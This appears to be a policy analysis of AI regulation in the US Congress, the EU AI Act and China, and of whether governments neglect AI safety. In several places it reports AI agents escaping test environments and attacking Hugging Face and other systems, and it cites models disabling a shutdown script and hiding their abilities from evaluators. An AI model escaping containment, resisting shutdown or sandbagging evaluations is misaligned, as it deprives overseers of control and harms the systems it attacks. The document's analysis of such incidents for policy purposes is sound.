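Hickenlooper (2026) wrote on 19 November to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead the Senate's Democrats. He asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" that would support independent evaluation of models, reduce cyber and biological risks, and hold AI companies accountable. He also wrote that Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems cannot advance on their own beyond human control. Trahan's revised bill is milder and would require disclosure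 and audits of such work. Her version is easier to enforce, because AI already does part of the research at the leading companies and a ban would need a limit on how much it may do.

Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee on AI to add to the work of existing committees. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had proposed one in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Van Hollen supported a joint committee, but Schumer beat him on 1 December and has not said what he thinks of the idea. Baird wants a commission of legislators, former officials, developers and independent experts that would deliver its first report within six months. She cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose recommendations Congress turned into law. A commission could help undecided members, but Congress should not need six months of study to require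 incident reporting.

Incident reporting may have the best chance of passing. Wiblin sees signs that very large majorities support it, as well as protecting whistleblowers and requiring kill switches. Reporting would place little burden on developers, and it would have given federal officials an early account of the events of summer 2026.

A kill switch would work only on copies of a model that the developer controls, not on copies that others have downloaded or stolen. Someone would also have to notice the problem in time. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack had peaked.

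Mandatory evaluation would change more, depending on who carries it out. Hawley told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted to "firm it up". The bill he and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in the tests. This is much stronger than the voluntary testing under Trump's executive order.

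The most radical proposal comes from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would halt development of the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before such models were deployed. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, and people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

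Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The bill's definition of superintelligence is a weakness. Computers already exceed human ability at many tasks, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when a system is better across a broad enough range. A developer might also learn only after building a model that it met the definition. The approval system would partly solve this, since officials would examine models as they approached that threshold. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, but it would almost certainly face a veto.

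Republicans in Congress disagree about the risks of AI and how to regulate it. Mike Johnson, the outgoing Speaker of the House, says that warnings about AI wiping out humanity are overstated and that companies can "self-police". He opposes a moratorium on AI development because China would catch up. That is a serious argument against a pause, but not against requiring incident reports, which would barely slow companies down. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's description of the risk as a "hoax", but wants the industry to write the first rules and Congress to make some of them law. Cruz, who supported the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, said in November that he hoped both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

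More than two dozen representatives have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican. They plan to help write bills and to brief Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. But several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, six days after Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI. It seems unlikely that all of them had weighed the risk and decided against acting.

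Trump cannot veto a congressional investigation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress convenes. Wiblin wants committees to ask developers under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld any embarrassing safety tests. The answers would help legislators write better rules, and could be available long before any new law takes effect.

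## The European Union's AI Act and its enforcement

The European Union has stronger powers over frontier developers than any American state. Its AI Act makes the developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine these developers or take a model off the European market. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Its main weakness became obvious in the summer of 2026, when models escaped from their developers' tests and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied.

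### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose AI models. Software that ranks job applicants would be "high-risk" and face strict requirements, a spam filter would face almost none, and the Act would ban a few uses. This scheme does not suit a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which can rank applicants, filter spam and do many other tasks.

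National governments added a first provision on general-purpose AI to the draft Act in December 2022, and the European Parliament went further in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for models and favoured codes of conduct, partly to avoid burdening young European developers such as Mistral. The compromise of December 2023 placed light duties on the developers of all general-purpose models and heavier duties on those of the most capable ones.

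| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on a text with rules for models |
| March–May 2024 | Parliament and governments adopt the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | Experts publish the Code of Practice for models |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on model developers begin |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, which delays the high-risk rules, enters into force |
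| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties on models |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin, in two stages |

Almost 32 months passed between the compromise and the first day the Commission could enforce it. Even at the slower of the two rates AISI found, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete grows sixteenfold in that time. The legislators allowed for some of this by letting the Commission adjust the technical thresholds without repeating the whole legislative process.

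### What developers have to do

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many other products, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties mostly help authors and business customers, and do little to prevent severe harm.

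The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is less dangerous than the figure suggests. The Commission can also add a model below the EU threshold, which partly answers Newsom's objection that a small model might be as dangerous as a large one.

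A developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattack.

Releasing a model openly does not remove these duties. Developers of open models can skip some of the documentation, but only if the model poses no systemic risk, according to the news site Arab48.

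Under the AI Act, developers can release a model without the Commission's permission. They are responsible for judging whether it is safe enough, and officials can challenge that judgement.

### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to do a proper evaluation or how much risk is too much. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice for the Commission, which supplies some of that detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

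The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. A third, on safety and security, applies only to those with systemic risk. It requires a developer to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The developer must also send the regulator a report on each new model and, in most cases, have independent experts test it. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

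Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul in 2024, and they still choose their own level of acceptable risk. But no official body was responsible for reviewing the Seoul promises, while the Code requires a company to send its framework to an authority that can ask questions and impose a fine.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers severe risks. Meta refused to sign and complained of legal uncertainty, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*. None of China's leading developers was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. The Act still binds companies that did not sign, and they must show in some other way that they comply.

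### What the Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to begin. It delayed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure. It delayed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

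The postponement has two practical reasons stated in the law, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and some member states were late in setting up their national authorities. Both problems were real. A hospital supplier, for example, can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But European institutions and governments caused much of the delay themselves, so these problems only partly excuse the postponement.

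Critics say that the EU gave in to industry and to Washington, and there is circumstantial evidence for this. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration had been attacking European technology laws since Vance's speech in Paris. The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, published by the Future of Life Institute. But the Commission might have missed the original dates even without the pressure, since the standards would have been late anyway.

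The delay did not affect the duties on models, which had already applied for almost a year when the Omnibus entered into force. The Commission also received its power to fine developers on schedule. The delay postponed rules for products such as recruitment software and lifts, so it seems poorly suited to pleasing American frontier developers, if that was the aim. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

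The delay matters most for AI safety in critical infrastructure. An electricity company that uses AI to help run its network will have no duties under the high-risk rules until the end of 2027, although the developer of the underlying model already has duties of its own.

### The AI Office and its staff

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for models. It also oversees AI products built on the developer's own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A frontier developer therefore deals mainly with the AI Office instead of regulators in 27 member states.

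A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, advises both levels and can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Its members have other jobs, so they cannot replace permanent staff.

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures to the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Other counts of the safety staff are slightly lower. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a tportal article that draws on Politico, gives 37. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens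 AI-polis*, the researcher Théophile Touzet estimates about 35, and the article says the work will probably need more than 150.

About 40 European Commission officials have to check the safety work of every leading AI developer in the world. Britain's AISI has more than twice as many staff, though it has no law to enforce. The Commission's officials need to know enough to recognize a bad safety test, but they do not need to repeat all of a company's tests themselves.

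At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 posts in the safety and compliance units will become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts, so the new staff may not arrive until 2027.

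The office has had trouble hiring from the start. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but had not worked directly on AI safety. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission did not announce an appointment until summer 2026. The unit did recruit some well-regarded researchers, including one from AISI. Dagens PS blames the slow hiring largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match what AI companies offer.

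Before August 2026 the office also had to rely on the goodwill of the companies it was about to regulate. It spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. AISI, a small institute that companies trusted, had published its own tests of the model in April.

### What a fine could cost

The Commission can now demand information, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. No American official has comparable powers so clearly written into law.

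The Commission can also fine companies under Article 101 of the Act if they break the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 would be 3 per cent of that, or about $390 million. California's frontier AI law allows $1 million per violation. If the Commission decided in 2027, it would use OpenAI's 2026 revenue instead, so the maximum would probably be much higher. The actual fine would depend on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

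A company can also receive a fine for obstructing the regulator, even if its model turns out to be perfectly safe. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the text, which covers ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% for these offences, but the Act sets the same 3% for all of them.)

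Before fining an American AI company, the Commission has to consider how Washington would respond. After it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Tariffs could easily cost Europe more than any fine on OpenAI would bring in. The power to fine still has some use, but the risk of tariffs gives the Commission a reason to settle cases quietly.

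In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers where discussions are not enough. This approach is sensible if companies are mostly willing to comply, because engineers explain more in a meeting than lawyers do in a letter. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is effective.

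### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it received them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives that date. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then.)

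The European Commission sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

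Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with one. This is a little less certain because the requests are titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq notes that, for other AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. Virkkunen says in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that every company replied, so the question did not matter in practice.

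The August requests were general. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents of the summer. It wanted to know how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been an earlier round.)

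By 6 November, 108 days had passed since OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission had been talking to both companies, and they had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Even so, the Commission waited a long time before formally asking how many incidents there were.

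The Act's reporting duty seems to have worked in part. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, according to Euractiv, whereas Australia had to wait for an email to a public inbox. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that Brussels learned of some cases from the press and does not have a complete picture. She adds that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, but a regulator can require better monitoring.

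Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Several campaign groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, have asked EU leaders to let the AI Office go beyond asking questions by running its own evaluations and, where necessary, imposing fines and ordering withdrawals. They point out that the strictest duties rely largely on developers' own reports. Uuk's newsletter reports both complaints. The second matters more, because a regulator that only sends questionnaires depends on honest answers, and 40 people cannot verify many of them.

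### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. On 4 December a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If proceedings begin, the companies have a good defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The escapes happened during tests, and most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model.

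A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing, but begin to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading fits the purpose of the testing exemption, which was to let researchers experiment without paperwork, not to excuse damage to other people's computers. But an agent that breaks into a server has not been offered for sale, and a court may find it hard to treat the break-in as putting a model on the market. The reading would also make the law apply only after containment had failed, when the developer could do little to prevent the escape.

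Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This seems more promising, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Virkkunen likewise says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. OpenAI could reply that an unreleased model does not yet count as a general-purpose AI model under the Act, whose definition excludes models used only for research before release. The Commission would then have to show that OpenAI's duties for its released models extended to how it tested the next one.

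California's law avoids this dispute by expressly covering models that a company uses only internally. The EU could amend the Act to do the same. If the Commission opens a case and the companies challenge it, the EU courts may take years to rule, and developers will have trained several more generations of models by then.

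## China's rules for AI and its treatment of severe risks

China had binding rules on AI before the EU did, and its regulator can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes a set of tests. The tests mainly cover the chatbot's answers, especially on political subjects. On loss of control and biological weapons, China has warnings from its leaders, three editions of a detailed but non-binding framework and, since 2026, drafts of stricter rules. China still had no general AI law in December 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026).

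### Five sets of binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, writes separate rules for particular kinds of AI service, usually together with several ministries.

| Rules on | In force since | Main duties | Mainly protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register the algorithm; let users turn recommendations off | Control of news, consumers |
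| Synthetic content ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Label deepfakes; check users' identity | Social stability, people whose faces are copied |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Pass a safety assessment; keep out forbidden content | Political control, users |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file | The public, against deception |
| Human-like interaction services | July 2026 | Limit emotional manipulation; protect minors | Children, vulnerable users |

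The first two sets of rules responded to concerns that had little to do with severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to Toutiao, a news app that threatened the Communist Party's ability to choose which stories reached readers. The rules on synthetic content followed a craze for face-swapping videos.

The generative AI rules came much faster. They took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and almost three years before the EU could enforce its own rules for models. Seven Chinese government bodies issued them together. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies to uphold "socialist core values" and exclude content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also forbid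 pornography and the promotion of terrorism, as the laws of many other countries do.

The newest rules cover AI companions, which may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or extreme emotional reactions, according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The CAC seems to enforce its rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that it sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules.

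### How a chatbot gets approved

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot based on its own model must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description that officials apply broadly. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that a company needs only a lighter registration if it builds an app on another company's approved model.

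The company first files its algorithm, naming the people responsible and describing what the algorithm does, how the company monitors it and what happens in an emergency. Filing can take up to 40 working days, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*

It then files the model itself, with a safety assessment that has to meet numerical thresholds. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy that helps companies with the process, lists them:

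- Reviewers read 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- An automated check covers 10% of the training data, and at least 98% must pass.
- The model answers 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model receives 300 prompts that it should refuse, and must refuse at least 95%.

A further 300 harmless prompts test whether the model refuses too often. The company sends the file to the local branch of the CAC, whose officials can try the model themselves, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. When researchers investigated the process in 2024, Chinese lawyers and documents sometimes contradicted each other about the details. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing, so a company may struggle to predict what officials will want.

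A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That tolerance is reasonable for rude or inaccurate answers, but even one answer with working instructions for growing a pathogen may be too many. The 2024 version of the testing standard mentioned AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps to make biological or chemical weapons. However, it included no tests for these dangers, only an instruction for companies to pay attention to them.

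The process has not stopped companies from launching products. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed it, including DeepSeek's, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). AppInChina put the number at 988 as of 30 June 2026.

The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did, these rules would probably not apply. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

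### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's fullest official account of severe AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, publishes it under the CAC's guidance. The framework is not binding, but it could preview future standards and possibly regulations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

TC260 has made loss of control look less remote with each edition. In September 2024, it wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, it added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

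The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026. It cites reports that models have already disabled a shutdown script, hidden their abilities from evaluators, and broken out of a test and into real systems to improve their scores. The last example is evidently the Hugging Face attack, although TC260 does not name it. The preface adds that AI is starting to speed up its own development, and that people need to watch whether this outruns their ability to foresee and control it. AISI's directors gave Burnham much the same warning eleven weeks later.

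The framework has other purposes too. It makes innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chip supplies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* notes that it also covers threats to national ideology and that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides. TC260 published the framework shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, so some of it was probably written with the Americans in mind.

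The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for protecting the Party's rule as well as for preventing accidents. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This criticism is a good reason not to count censorship as AI safety, but it applies less to the passages on loss of control, since an agent that cannot be shut down is dangerous under any government.

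### What is binding and what is not

Most of what China has on severe risks is still voluntary or unfinished.

| Measure | Date | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, revised 2025 and 2026 | Loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and much else | No |
| Companies' AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | Testing models and protecting them | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Monitoring of AI risks, in general terms | Yes, but it adds no duties for developers |
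| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Official guidance; penalties unclear |
| Industry pact on AI agents | November 2026 | Monitoring and emergency stops | No |
| National standard for agent safety | In drafting | Safety of AI agents | Yes, once adopted |
| Export controls on AI | Draft, October 2026 | Misuse abroad and control of technology | Yes, once adopted |

The amended Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI that promises state support for research and better monitoring of risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that it creates no new binding duties. Concordia AI is a research group in Beijing and Singapore that follows Chinese policy closely.

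Under the May policy, which is more specific, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. Reuters calls the policy "rules" in CNA's version of its report and "guidelines" in The Straits Times' version, which reflects uncertainty about what happens to a company that ignores it.

The mandatory national standard for agents could matter most, because companies would have to comply with it. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its value will depend on how strict its tests are and whether it applies while a developer is still testing an agent.

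On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up work on AI legislation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that the planned safety standards would run from development to operation. Wang also said developers should be open about risks, incidents and security flaws. Such rules could close the gap for models in testing. But the government had an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 and later dropped it, so the announcement is so far weak evidence that a law will follow.

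The draft export controls mix safety and industrial policy. They cover 23 AI technologies, including core technology for some very large models and for models ranked among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control. But the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, which anyone abroad can download and misuse. Like the American controls on Anthropic's models, it would also do nothing about domestic misuse.

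### What leaders, scientists and companies have done

Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had made a similar point in Davos in January 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* quotes him comparing AI to a car whose driver cannot confidently accelerate without working brakes. He also said China would not take part in reckless competition.

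Officials have since described the danger more precisely. On 1 September, six weeks after OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, Wang Lihong of the CAC called for vigilance against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. This response was only a speech, though it came sooner than the first letter from a US senator.

In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank that advises the government accepted that loss of control was a risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The ranking reflects a considered disagreement about urgency rather than neglect, though the events of 2026 have made it look too relaxed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports the same institute's finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

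China's counterpart to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes, not a new testing agency, and it has no power over companies. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, it hosted the first plenary session devoted to AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Much of the association's work is explaining Chinese views to foreigners.

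Seventeen Chinese companies signed the safety commitments of December 2024, which resemble those from Seoul. On 4 November 2026, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a pact on AI agents. It calls for risk assessments and for mechanisms that halt an agent when it behaves abnormally, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). There is no known penalty for breaking the commitments or the pact.

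The companies' handling of their models in 2026 is better evidence. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, so outsiders cannot download the full version and alter it. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) connects these decisions to the government's October proposal. But Z.AI, another leading developer, had already reviewed its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the model's weights in August. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason, since it is easier to charge for a model that customers cannot download.

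These precautions came late for some users, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. On the other hand, Hugging Face used an older Z.AI model to investigate the July attack because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for that work.

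Safeguards against loss of control seem to be improving more slowly than those against misuse. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that its tests of frontier models had found progress on misuse but none on loss of control. Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped one of AISI's test environments, although it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

### Who is responsible

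The CAC is the most powerful regulator and approves models for public use. The NDRC is preparing legislation, but it also promotes AI throughout the economy, so it has an interest in keeping the rules light. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the companies. Its research academy runs safety assessments and invites developers to register for them, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes. The assessments therefore depend on developers' cooperation, much as AISI's do. The Ministry of Science and Technology helps set rules for research, the Ministry of Public Security polices crime, and the commerce ministry handles exports. TC260 turns policy into technical standards.

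No public document gives any of these bodies a clear duty to test a frontier model for severe risks before its release. The Communist Party has authority over all of them and can settle their disputes, while the White House has no such authority over Congress. It is unclear how much money or how many staff China devotes to testing for severe risks, so outsiders can judge its statements and laws much better than its technical capacity.

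Lawmakers also removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November. At the same session, they ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports both decisions but gives no reason for the removal.

### Two common claims about China

Chinese officials do not ignore severe risks from AI, although people who oppose regulation in the West often say that China does not care about AI safety and that restraint elsewhere is therefore pointless. Since 2024 Chinese officials have described loss of control in increasing detail, and they are drafting a mandatory standard for agents. They have also shown that they will accept a delay. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, although the main worry then was content.

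A more defensible version of the claim is that China will not slow its AI development for the sake of safety. Beijing is pushing AI into every industry. On the day TC260 published its third framework, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed American executives' calls for a slower pace as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. China is therefore unlikely to join a pause proposed by its competitors, but other safety measures can still be useful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal came from an American company, and a reporting rule in the United States would have been useful regardless of what Beijing did.

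The other claim is that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States. This is clearly true of chatbots and other public services, which American companies can launch without a regulator's approval. American law also gives officials no power to require that a chatbot uphold the government's values, and few Americans would want them to have that power.

The comparison is much closer for severe risks. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report some incidents, while China has no equivalent law for frontier developers. Chinese officials can pressure a company without such a law, and a company that depends on the CAC's approval for its next product will probably listen. But officials do not appear to have publicly forced any developer to withdraw a model because of its dangerous capabilities, as the American government did with Anthropic's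 in June 2026.

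## Arguments that governments neglect AI safety, and the replies

The charge that governments neglect AI safety rests on four claims:

1. AI could plausibly cause severe harm within a few years.
2. Governments make little effort to prevent that harm, compared with what is at stake.
3. Developers will not do enough on their own.
4. Government action now would reduce the risk.

The charge that governments neglect AI safety holds only if all four claims are true. If developers policed themselves well, for example, a small public effort would be sensible rather than neglectful. Opponents of regulation differ in which claim they reject.

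### How soon severe harm could come

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

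A government can justify acting on this forecast without believing it is likely. If, for illustration, such an attack would cost $200 billion and had a 1% chance of happening in any given year, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year. Raising the budget of CAISSI, the American testing centre, from $10 million to $100 million would then pay for itself if it cut that chance by 0.045 percentage points, to 0.955%. But if the true chance is one in a million, the expected loss is only $200,000 a year, and even the present budget is too large. The result depends almost entirely on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows how to measure.

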